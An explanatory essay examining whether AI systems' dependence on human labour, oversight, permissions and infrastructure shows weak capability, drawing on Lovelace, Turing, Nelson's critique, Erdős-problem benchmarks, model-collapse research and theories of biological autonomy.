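# What AI systems' dependence on people shows about their capability and autonomy

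## What AI systems need people for, and what that can show

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini depend on people at every stage. People write the text the systems learn from, grade their answers, tell them what to do, correct their mistakes, and build and repair the machines they run on. Hardly anyone disputes this, but writers disagree about what it shows. Some conclude that systems so reliant on human labour have little ability of their own. Others answer that the reliance mostly reflects what companies and laws permit the systems to do, software's lack of a body, and the cost of replacing people who already do the work well enough.

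The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that generate text by predicting which words are likely to follow a given prompt. A chatbot only returns that text to its user. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act. Anthropic (2026), which develops Claude, gives the examples of writing and running code, or using websites and apps on a computer.

### The people behind one request

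Suppose the owner of a small online shop notices that her checkout page adds sales tax twice, and she asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent opens the shop's files, runs the checkout program, changes two lines and runs the program again. Within a few minutes, the page shows the right total.

Many people contributed to those few minutes of work. Years earlier, programmers had posted code online, along with complaints about similar bugs. Contract workers had graded the model's answers during training. Engineers had designed the training and written the software that gives the model access to files. The owner set the goal, approved the change and typed in the password to her payment service. Technicians kept the data centre running, operators were on shift at a power plant, and factory workers had made the chips. A reviewer may later read and rate the exchange. These contributions fall into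 five kinds of dependence: training labour, direction, intervention, permission and legal standing, and physical upkeep.

Much of the *training labour* comes from people who did not know they were supplying it. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next words in a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text for that model (a token is a word or part of one), along with more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ChatGPT users' conversations, subject to privacy settings. OpenAI also generated some of the material with its own earlier models, and Anthropic lists text from other models among the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5. This synthetic data reduces the human share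 of the material but still depends on people, because the older models learned from human writing.

A model fresh from pre-training tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including abusive ones. Developers use human judgments to change this, most often through reinforcement learning with human feedback, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, human annotators rank several possible answers by some criterion, such as how harmful they are. Second, where more than one annotator has ranked the same answer, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a program that can score any possible answer. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Once the reward model exists, nobody has to look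 at each new answer, so the annotators' judgments influence answers they never see.

Roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each, on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Some of these people were Anthropic staff. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and use their data, quotes the company's description of the tasks: choosing the better of several outputs, evaluating outputs against a range of criteria, and attacking the model to find its weak points. Other work of this sort is more specialised and much grimmer. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025) describes people who sort and annotate thousands of crime-scene images so that a system can learn to write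 autopsy reports.

beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, an extract from a magazine feature, explains that grading alone had produced chatbots that sounded clever but remained unreliable. Software was the exception, because a computer can check automatically whether code runs and prints the right result, so models could improve by trial and error. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work. By the firms' own counts, Mercor, which supplies these professionals, has about 30,000 of them on its platform each week, and its competitor Scale AI has more than 700,000 graduates. Longreads, quoting the same feature, adds that the total may keep rising while any particular job lasts only until the machines can mimic it. The workforce can therefore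 grow even as models need less and less help with each task they have already learned.

*Direction* means setting goals. The agent did not decide that the tax error mattered or that the shop should exist. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. One question was whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. Developers also supply direction earlier, through training. Anthropic trains Claude towards values it has set down in a document it calls a constitution. The immediate instruction can also come from another AI system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. In the paper's example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and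 the chatbot calls on a second agent with medical knowledge. The chatbot is the second agent's user, although the person's question started the process.

An *intervention* is any point at which a person corrects, approves, redirects or takes over a system's work. For example, the shop's agent may at first have removed the tax on delivery charges as well, and the owner told it to put that back. Feng and colleagues mention an agent that repeats a search for papers endlessly, or cites references that do not exist, until the user takes control. When a system is set up so that a person regularly approves or takes part in its actions, it is usually said to have a human in the loop. Some interventions come too late to help the user whose request led to them. In 2025 Google relied on thousands of contract workers to rate and moderate the output of Gemini and of its search summaries, according to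 a Guardian investigation excerpted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). A low rating can improve a later version of the product, so it counts as both an intervention and training labour. Other interventions are hidden from customers. Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, writes that companies often pass tasks that machines do badly to low-paid workers, who do by hand what customers think is automatic.

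The agent could have typed the password but had no right to have it. This kind of dependence, *permission and legal standing*, covers all cases in which a person must act because a rule, a contract or an access control reserves the act for people. Feng and colleagues give two everyday examples, an article behind a paywall and an account that needs sign-in credentials. In the shop, the owner holds the account with the payment service and answers to the tax office if the sums are wrong. An approval click can involve two kinds of dependence, since the click itself is an intervention and the rule that requires it falls under permission. The distinction matters because the click may catch a mistake or may only satisfy the rule.

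*Physical upkeep* is the work of making the hardware, powering it and keeping it running. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI trained the model at a site in Texas on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. Oracle (2026) counts more than 8,000 construction workers so far on its data-centre site at Abilene, also in Texas, and expects to hire nearly 8,000 people in four states once its AI data centres are operating. Fortune (2026) cites a trade estimate that electrical work makes up 45% to 70% of the cost of building a data centre. Finished data centres need engineers to keep them running, and the operator Digital Realty told Fierce Network that it has to train these engineers from scratch because nobody else does. According to Deloitte, data centres also need power-plant operators to manage on-site power and backup systems. The hardware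 also depends on the people who mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips.

### Capability, autonomy and self-sufficiency

People on both sides of the argument talk about what an AI system can do "on its own". The phrase can refer to three properties, and much of the disagreement arises because people switch between them.

*Capability* is what a system can do when it has the tools, access and instructions that a task requires, so a system is no less capable because someone has to give it access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) uses this idea when it says that GPT-6 Astra can, "with the right tools and access", find unknown security flaws in well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step.

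*Autonomy* is how far a system works without human involvement. It can mean what the system could do alone or what it is allowed to do alone, and a model could have a great deal of autonomy in the first sense but very little in the second. Feng and colleagues use the word in something close to the second sense. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intended it to run without its user, and they grade it by the role left to that user.

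*Self-sufficiency* is a property of a whole population of AI systems together with its machines. In Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI, Ajeya Cotra defines AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. To do this, they would need chips, power stations, and robots to maintain both.

The shop's agent shows that capability, permitted autonomy and self-sufficiency can vary separately. It found and repaired the fault, so it has the capability for this job. If the owner has set it to stop for approval before every edit, it has almost no permitted autonomy. She can change that setting with one click, and the agent will then work through the night without her, but its skill at repairs will not change. Its self-sufficiency is zero under either setting, since it would stop as soon as the power plant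 did. An agent can also have more autonomy than capability. Feng and colleagues describe one whose only tool is a calculator but which processes large volumes of sums in the background with nobody watching.

### The inference in dispute

With these terms in place, the argument from dependence to weakness looks like this:

1. AI systems cannot do their work without people.
2. A system that cannot do its work without people has little ability of its own.
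3. Therefore, AI systems have little ability of their own.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 1 is true of all five kinds of dependence. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on premise 2, and on what "ability of its own" means there. If it means self-sufficiency, premise 2 is close to a definition, and the conclusion is correct but unsurprising. If it means permitted autonomy, premise 2 is false for any system that works unsupervised on hardware that people maintain. If it means capability, premise 2 is contested.

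Premise 2 cannot be right as a general rule about capability, because it would apply to people as well. A surgeon learned from teachers, operates on patients whom other doctors refer to her, holds a licence that a board can withdraw, and relies on electricians to keep the hospital running. Nobody infers that she cannot operate. But if a senior colleague had to take over in every second operation, that would count against her skill, even though all surgeons depend on somebody. Dependence is therefore only sometimes evidence of weakness, and premise 2 is better put as a question about how much a particular instance of dependence should change our estimate of capability.

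### Weighing dependence as evidence

Probability theory has a standard answer, Bayes' rule, which is simplest in the form of odds. Take two rival hypotheses about the shop's agent. Call it "weak" if it would fail at most repairs of this sort even with the right tools, access and instructions, and "strong" if it would manage most of them. The prior odds are the odds of weak against strong before some new observation, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Then

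posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the system is weak, divided by its probability if the system is strong.

Suppose the observation is that the agent needs electricity. Weak and strong agents both certainly need it, so the observation has a probability of 1 in either case, and the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. Multiplying any starting odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, so an observer who started at odds of 3 to 1 that the agent was weak (a probability of 75%) should still be at 3 to 1. The number of electricians the data centre employs is therefore no evidence about whether the agent can repair a checkout page.

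Suppose people frequently have to correct factual errors in the agent's work. As an illustration with invented numbers, let the probability of frequent correction be 0.8 if the system is weak and 0.2 if it is strong, since even good systems make mistakes and some users check obsessively. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so even odds become odds of 4 to 1 that the system is weak, which is a probability of 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. An observer who had good reason to think the system strong, and began at odds of 1 to 4 that it was weak, would end at even odds. Frequent correction is therefore evidence of weakness, but a strong enough prior can outweigh it.

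Both probabilities need to be estimated, because the ratio depends equally on how often weak systems need correction and how often strong ones do. Knowing that weak systems need a great deal of correction is not enough. Repeated corrections may also share a cause. If ten corrections all stem from one gap in the agent's knowledge of tax law, they are not ten independent observations, and multiplying by 4 ten times would overstate the evidence.

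The ratio can also fall below 1. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions because GPT-6 Astra had become so capable of carrying them out. If developers restrict strong systems more tightly than weak ones, seeing a tight restriction should make an observer slightly less inclined to think the system is weak.

An observation's likelihood ratio depends on which two hypotheses it is used to compare. For example, the fact that AI systems run on electricity supplied by people is no evidence about how capable they are. But it nearly settles whether they are self-sufficient, because a self-sufficient population would not need those people.

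There are four competing views on how to read the evidence. The sceptical view, found in Scientific American's *ChatGPT and Other Language AIs Are Nothing without Humans*, is that the human labour behind a language model is a sign of how little the model can do. A second is that only systems that produce and maintain themselves, as organisms do, should be called autonomous. No present AI system meets that standard, however well it performs. A third, shared by those who agree with Feng and colleagues, is that capability and autonomy are separate, so the amount of human involvement may reflect a designer's decision rather than a limit of the machine. Finally, Cotra proposes in Planned Obsolescence that we watch for the point at which AI systems could carry on with no humans left.

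## The view that dependence shows how little the machine can do

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate" anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the remark as an early warning against hype about computing. She also quotes its less famous continuation, in which Lovelace expected the engine to influence science indirectly, because people would see a problem differently after recasting it for the machine. On this account, the new ideas would still come from people.

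A century later, Alan Turing (1950) answered the objection in his essay on whether machines can think. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machines she had evidence about, which left open whether somebody might build one that learns. He then considered two variants of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work was not "simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". If having been taught rules out originality, scientists cannot be original either. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because a person who knows the rules and the starting data does not automatically know everything that follows from them.

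Turing's most relevant reply for today's systems comes near the end of the essay, where he proposes building a simple "child" program and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it, and could reward good work without knowing how the machine produced it, so Lovelace's description would no longer fit. Developers now train language models in roughly this way, and no engineer wrote down the rules by which a coding agent finds a doubled sales tax. But Turing conceded that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". He had shown only that a machine that depends on teachers might originate something, and we need evidence to tell whether any real machine does.

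Recent sceptics have shifted attention from the programmer's orders to the workforce. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021), a book on the mines, warehouses and data sets behind the technology, makes the best-known claim, that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent. She argues that AI is not artificial because it consists of minerals, fuel and human labour, and not intelligent because the systems can discern nothing without extensive training on large data sets or predefined rules and rewards. The second argument is weak because a system that could discern nothing before its training may discern a great deal afterwards.

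Bender makes the fuller case. "AI is always people", she writes, quoting her own 2025 book with Alex Hanna, and she finds human work in every part of the process. Even the puzzles that web users solve to prove they are human have supplied training data for Google's text-recognition and self-driving systems. She also argues that the machine looks cleverer than it is because making sense of language requires us to imagine a mind behind the words, and we do this by reflex even when a mechanical process produced them. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that used a few simple rules to turn a user's statements back into questions, and he was shocked that people confided in it. On her view, people supply both the material behind the output and the understanding that they, as readers, think they see in it.

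### Labour, credit and ability

This body of writing makes three claims. The *labour claim* is that companies hide and underpay much of the human work behind AI. The *credit claim* is that some of the credit for an AI system's output belongs to people. The *ability claim* is that the machine has little ability of its own. Writers often present evidence for the labour and credit claims as if it also supported the ability claim, but most of it does not.

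John P. Nelson's 2023 essay on ChatGPT, reprinted in Scientific American, cites a Time investigation into Kenyan workers who spent thousands of hours labelling racist, sexist and violent text for no more than $2 an hour. Many reported psychological distress. If OpenAI had paid them $200 an hour for the same labels, it would have trained the same model, with the same abilities and faults. The wage is good evidence about OpenAI and its contractors, but not about what the model can do. Hiding workers' involvement affects the claim about ability only when they are secretly doing the machine's task for it.

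Credit is more complicated, as a recent case in mathematics shows. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had developed the proof with an internal version of Claude, and he released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community certified the classical result a day later. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports how Alpöge divides the credit. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement, but one of its techniques fails for whole numbers. He says he had the idea of replacing that technique with a series of transformations,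 and Claude established how many the proof required. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and he admits he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out.

Stepanov and Alpöge deserve credit for this proof, though the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether Alpöge should receive its million-dollar prize. But if Alpöge's account is right, the machine supplied steps that he could not have supplied himself at the time, so the claim that the machine can do little is false in this case.

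Dependence does weaken the evidence for a model's ability, however, when someone else supplied the decisive step. Relying on the published literature does not, since every mathematician and every model does so. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had solved a prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. An academic then suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. If he were right, he would deserve more credit, and the proof would be weaker evidence that the model can find such things by itself.

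### Nelson's argument, step by step

Nelson's essay is useful because it tries to derive the ability claim from the way language models work. The argument runs as follows:

1. A language model predicts which words should come next, using patterns in its training text.
2. It therefore favours what people have often written, whether or not it is true.
3. People write conflicting things about most subjects, so the text alone does not tell the model which answer to give.
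4. Feedback from users, developers and contractors fills the gap by marking some answers as good and others as bad.
5. The model therefore never compares or evaluates anything itself. It produces text resembling what people wrote when *they* were evaluating, and leans towards the kind its raters liked.
6. Since people do all the understanding and evaluating, language models are "parasitic on human knowledge and labor".

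Nelson illustrates the second step with a toy training set of seven sentences about bears. Three of them are "Bears are secretly robots", and the others are ordinary facts, such as that bears have claws. Three of the four sentences that begin with "Bears are" continue with "secretly robots", so a model that copied these frequencies would complete "Bears are" that way 75% of the time.

Steps 1 and 4 fairly describe how the ChatGPT of 2023 was trained. Step 3 is a little too strong, since text contains many clues to its own reliability, and a model that predicts physics textbooks well must in some way treat them differently from joke forums. The main problem is the inference from step 4 to step 5. The fact that people supplied the standard for good answers does not show that the model cannot apply it to new cases. A student who learns what a valid proof is from a teacher's corrections may later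 find a hole in a proof the teacher has never seen. Another student may learn only what approved proofs look like. Both depended on the teacher to the same degree, so finding out which student understands validity requires testing them on an unfamiliar proof.

Some sceptics accept that test and expect the models to fail it. In *Artificial intelligence's limited 'intelligence'*, published in June 2026, Shahamiri argues that AI solves problems through familiarity rather than true reasoning. He says a model has taken in so much digitised knowledge that it rarely encounters a problem it has not already seen in some form. He adds that a child can tell cats from dogs after a few examples while a model needs tens of thousands, and that developers compensate for a model's weak arithmetic by giving it a calculator. The comparison with the child identifies a real difference in how efficiently an ability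 was acquired, but it doesn't show how large the ability now is. Using a calculator does not lower capability as defined here, since capability includes the use of suitable tools. The claim about familiarity matters most, and it can be checked along with Nelson's more specific claims.

### How the claims have fared

Nelson asked ChatGPT to summarise the plots of fictional works. It made only a few mistakes with *The Lord of the Rings*, but its accounts of *The Pirates of Penzance* and Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness* were, he wrote, close to a word game played with the characters' names. He concluded that the model needed human feedback on a topic as well as text about it. This is almost certainly no longer true for works as widely discussed as these. It may well still hold for an out-of-print novel that nobody has summarised online, and Shahamiri still reports that models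 give confident, false answers about things outside their training data. But asking for a summary without supplying the text mostly tests memory. A fair test of summarising would give the model the book, since a human reviewer who had not read the novel would do no better.

The claim that models cannot assess arguments is harder to settle, because in most fields people disagree about which assessment is right. Mathematics is an exception. In a project called First Proof, mathematicians contributed problems from their own research whose solutions they had found but not published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the project's second round, in which thirty expert referees marked proofs that four AI systems had written in ordinary mathematical prose. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. A system that produces a sound proof of an unfamiliar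 statement has, in effect, had to reject arguments that fail. This is much weaker evidence about whether it can judge a news report or compare public policies, and Nelson's doubt remains reasonable there.

Nelson's most important claim is that language models "can't reliably generate new knowledge". The evidence supported him when he made it and for some time afterwards. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that catalogues the many hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had only found published solutions that he had not known about. Finding them was useful, but it was retrieval, which fits Nelson's description rather well.

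### Sixty-eight open problems

The test that Adamczewski and Bloom published in September 2026 addresses most of the reasons for distrusting such announcements. They draw on the mathematician Terence Tao's complaints that companies announce successes and not failures, that they often don't disclose the cost or the amount of human guidance, and that the solution may already be in the training data. Bloom therefore chose 68 conjectures in advance, all open in August 2026. He included only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

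Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It worked without human guidance or internet access, using mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. A separate program then checked that the submission proved or disproved exactly the stated conjecture and added no assumptions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures and the four other models solved none.

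Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. These do not count towards the score, but they raised the number of conjectures GPT-6 Astra had solved at least once to five, at a total computing cost of over $220,000.

| Erdős problem | Subject | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
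| 1 | Sets in which every selection of members has a different total | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of products of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside dense networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How dense a network can be without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

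Problem 1 concerns sets of numbers in which every selection of members adds up to a different total, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} has the same property with a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest member of such a set of *n* numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known examples had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can be made arbitrarily small, so the conjecture is false. Adamczewski and Bloom left this success out of the official score because it cost $405.

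A score of 3% does not make the model reliable, but the two successes are much stronger evidence about its ability than the 66 failures. Human specialists had also failed to solve any of the 68 conjectures, despite decades of work on many of them, so 66 failures would be unsurprising from either a weak system or a very able one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system that only paraphrased its sources had a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving any of the conjectures, and that a system with real mathematical ability had a 1 in 2 chance. A single verified success would then be 500 times as probable if the system had the ability.

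A defender of Nelson can answer that the proofs might still be remixes. Adamczewski and Bloom partly agree, writing that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everybody had missed. But if the proofs are remixes, the machine still found something that specialists had overlooked. Human mathematicians build most of their proofs in much the same way, so denying that this kind of recombination shows ability would mean denying that most research does.

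Lovelace's objection is stronger when applied to the choice of questions. People chose every problem on the list, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it. Even after Lean confirms that a proof is valid, SiliconANGLE notes, a mathematician must still check that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

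Results since September have made the ability claim harder to defend. On 6 October OpenAI announced that agents running on an unreleased model had solved at least 372 of about 4,000 long-standing problems it had given them. Only 127 of the solutions came with code that guarantees their logical consistency, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose which problems the agents failed to solve, so Tao's complaint about unreported failures still applies. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the commentator thezvi, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt per problem and that OpenAI has withdrawn three of the manuscripts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions from anyone, with or without AI, listed 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures as settled by 29 October. By then, 28 winners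 of the Fields Medal, mathematics' most famous prize, had signed an open letter against AI companies' treatment of the subject. They feared that the companies would close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding, a concern that makes little sense unless the machines can solve the problems.

### Where the training signal comes from

Nelson's remaining claim is that human workers "will always be needed" for a model to keep improving. To assess this claim, we have to ask what the workers contribute.

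Turing noticed that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed their total number. The raters on Anthropic's feedback platforms produced about 133 million exchanges in a year. If each exchange yielded one verdict of better or worse, the verdicts would come to at most 133 million bits, or about 17 megabytes, roughly the size of a few photographs. A large language model, by comparison, can learn from trillions of words of text. The 17-megabyte estimate is crude, because some raters also write criteria and corrections, which carry far more information than a verdict. Still, 17 megabytes can hardly contain everything that goes into a good answer. Most of that must come from the text, and the verdicts mainly select among things the model can already produce. The text comes from people too, as Nelson says, but his emphasis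 on the raters makes their part look larger than it is.

In some fields the verdicts need not come from people. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is the classic demonstration. People built the program and gave it the rules but no human games, so its feedback came from the rules of the game. It began with random play and repeated a cycle. A neural network suggested promising moves, a search program looked ahead along them and usually found better ones, and training then adjusted the network to predict the improved moves and the winner of the game. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

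Developers have since applied a similar idea to language models, using problems whose answers a computer can check. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model, which it described in January 2025, the model wrote a group of answers to each problem and a program scored every answer. Training then made the better answers more likely, in proportion to

(score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

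If one answer in four is right and right answers score 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model shifts towards whatever reasoning led to the correct answer. DeepSeek reported that accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Nobody rated the individual answers. People had written the problems and the text the model first learned from, but one problem with a known answer can be used for any number of attempts.

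Researchers dispute how much new ability this creates. In 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the untrained ones caught up and often solved more problems. This suggests that the training mostly made models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve, and that the underlying ability came from pre-training on human text. The result concerns the models and methods of early 2025. Wherever the ability came from, a model that now finds the answer on its first attempt is more capable than it was before.

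Research on models that learn from their own output offers a better argument for Nelson's "always". In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on what they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and the output of later models gradually became repetitive nonsense. For example, if an unusual phrase makes up 1 in 1,000 entries and the next data set is a random sample of 1,000 entries, the chance that the phrase never appears is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the next model can't learn it.

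The experiment was severe, though, because each generation's data largely replaced the data before it. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text, the damage was minor. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year with the case in which developers keep all the old data and add the new. For a simple statistical model they could calculate the outcome. Let *E* be the error of the first generation. If each data set replaces the last, the error after *n* generations is *n* × *E*, which grows without limit. If the data sets accumulate in equal batches, the newest batch is only 1/*n* of the total, its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/*n*², and the error is at most

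*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds about 1.65 × *E*, however many generations follow. After ten generations the replaced data give an error of 10 × *E* and the accumulated data no more than 1.55 × *E*. Their experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast.

Model collapse therefore gives developers a reason to keep their human text, and perhaps to keep collecting more, since nothing in the calculation produces knowledge of events that nobody has recorded. It does not show that a person must judge each new batch of training data for models to improve. For example, a proof checked by Lean can be used as new training data without a human rater confirming that it is correct. Model collapse also has no bearing on the ability of an existing model, which can still prove theorems even if its successors are trained on worse data.

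### Why developers still pay experts

AI companies spend a lot on human judgment, which may seem odd if computers can check the answers. Bender cites figures from The Verge on Mercor, a firm that supplies doctors, lawyers, physicists, software engineers and other professionals to write and grade training material. In late 2025 Mercor was taking in revenue at a rate of $500 million a year, and investors valued it at $10 billion. The revenue figure doesn't show what the workers earn, and Bender argues that the people who broker this work make a lot of money from it while many of those who do it are poorly paid and have little job security.

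The spending is good evidence against the view that automatic checking has made human feedback obsolete. Companies would not pay doctors to write criteria for a good diagnosis if a program could write them equally well for less. Outside mathematics and software, Nelson's prediction has therefore held for at least three years, but that is too short a time to show that it will always hold.

The same spending is almost no evidence either way about how capable the models are. A developer will buy expert work as long as it improves the product by more than it costs, and that can be true of a poor model or a very good one. The kind of work may be better evidence than the amount. The Kenyan workers whom Nelson describes were marking text as abusive, a task that needs no professional training. A company that now pays physicists for their judgments has presumably found that cheaper judgments no longer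 improve the model enough in physics, which suggests that the model is already fairly good at it.

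## The view that only self-maintaining systems are autonomous

A bacterium's proteins and outer membrane wear out constantly, and it dies if it stops using the energy in its food to rebuild them. Some biologists and philosophers argue that only a system that maintains itself in this way is autonomous, because only such a system has a stake in what happens to it. On their view, an AI system remains a tool however well it performs, since people build it, repair it and set its goals. Many who hold this view work in theoretical biology or in enactive cognitive science, which treats thinking as something a living body does as it deals with its surroundings.

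### What living things do for themselves

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, from the Greek words for "self" and "making", in the early 1970s. Protevi's *Autopoiesis outline* quotes their description of an autopoietic machine as a "system of production of its own components". Those components must keep regenerating the network of processes that makes them, and they must mark the system off from its surroundings. In a cell, enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) make the molecules of the membrane. The membrane keeps the fluid inside at the composition that new proteins, including enzymes, need to fold into a working shape. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars while other firms supply its roof and its robots.

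Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, use a more exact version of the idea that draws heavily on the work of the philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. In this version, a constraint is a part that steers a process without being changed by it, as an enzyme steers a reaction. A system has *organisational closure* if each of its constraints helps to produce another and depends on another for its own production. A system with closure can still need matter and energy from outside, as every organism does, so a plant's need for sunlight does not count against its autonomy. A data centre with its own power station still lacks closure, because its computers do not make other computers.

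On this view, a living thing has goals because it can fail to stay alive. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, and nobody had to set that standard. Jaeger and colleagues state the rule as "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive". A computer program has nothing comparable at stake. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) points out that we can store an algorithm, erase it and reload it without affecting its performance. He accepts that software can select among tasks without human intervention, but he says it always does so for somebody else, who supplied the objective.

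### Two meanings of autonomy

By 2007 researchers who build artificial creatures were using "autonomous" for everything from living cells to remote-controlled Mars explorers. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, sorted these uses into two kinds. *Behavioural autonomy* is a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with an environment, and a system can have it even if a designer defined its identity and boundaries. *Constitutive autonomy* belongs to a system that produces its own identity, as a cell does. Neither is satisfactory as the only meaning of the word, because some behavioural definitions are so loose that a thermostat meets them and the constitutive definition excludes almost everything except organisms.

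Froese and colleagues quote a 1974 paper in which Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe apply the constitutive standard to machines. Under that standard, machines are not autonomous because their "realization and permanence as unities is not related to their operation". A robot is still the same robot when switched off, but a cell that stops working soon ceases to be a cell.

The autonomy that Feng and colleagues grade, how far an agent runs without its user, is behavioural. Anyone who moves from "does not maintain itself" to "can do little" therefore has to cross from one kind of autonomy to the other:

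| Step in the argument | Kind of autonomy |
|---|---|
| A living thing makes and repairs the parts that keep it going | Constitutive |
| It can fail and die, so some things are good or bad for it, and its goals are its own | Constitutive |
| People build and repair AI systems and set their goals, so AI systems are not autonomous | Constitutive |
| A system that is not autonomous can do little unless people direct it | Behavioural |

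The first three steps are reasonable, and the third is hard to dispute as a description of today's AI systems. The fourth step sounds plausible only because it uses "not autonomous" in a different sense.

Some of the best-informed supporters of the view do not take the fourth step. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) tests language models against three conditions for being an agent. *Individuality* requires a system to produce itself through its own activity, *normativity* requires it to generate its own norms or goals, and *interactional asymmetry* requires it to initiate and sustain its interactions with the world. The paper concludes that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third, and *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) agrees. But *Transforming Agency* also reports that the leading models of mid-2025 matched or exceeded human accuracy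 on many tests of reasoning and common sense. It calls a model "a library-that-talks" and warns that treating models as stupid machines leads people to overlook both the risks and the benefits.

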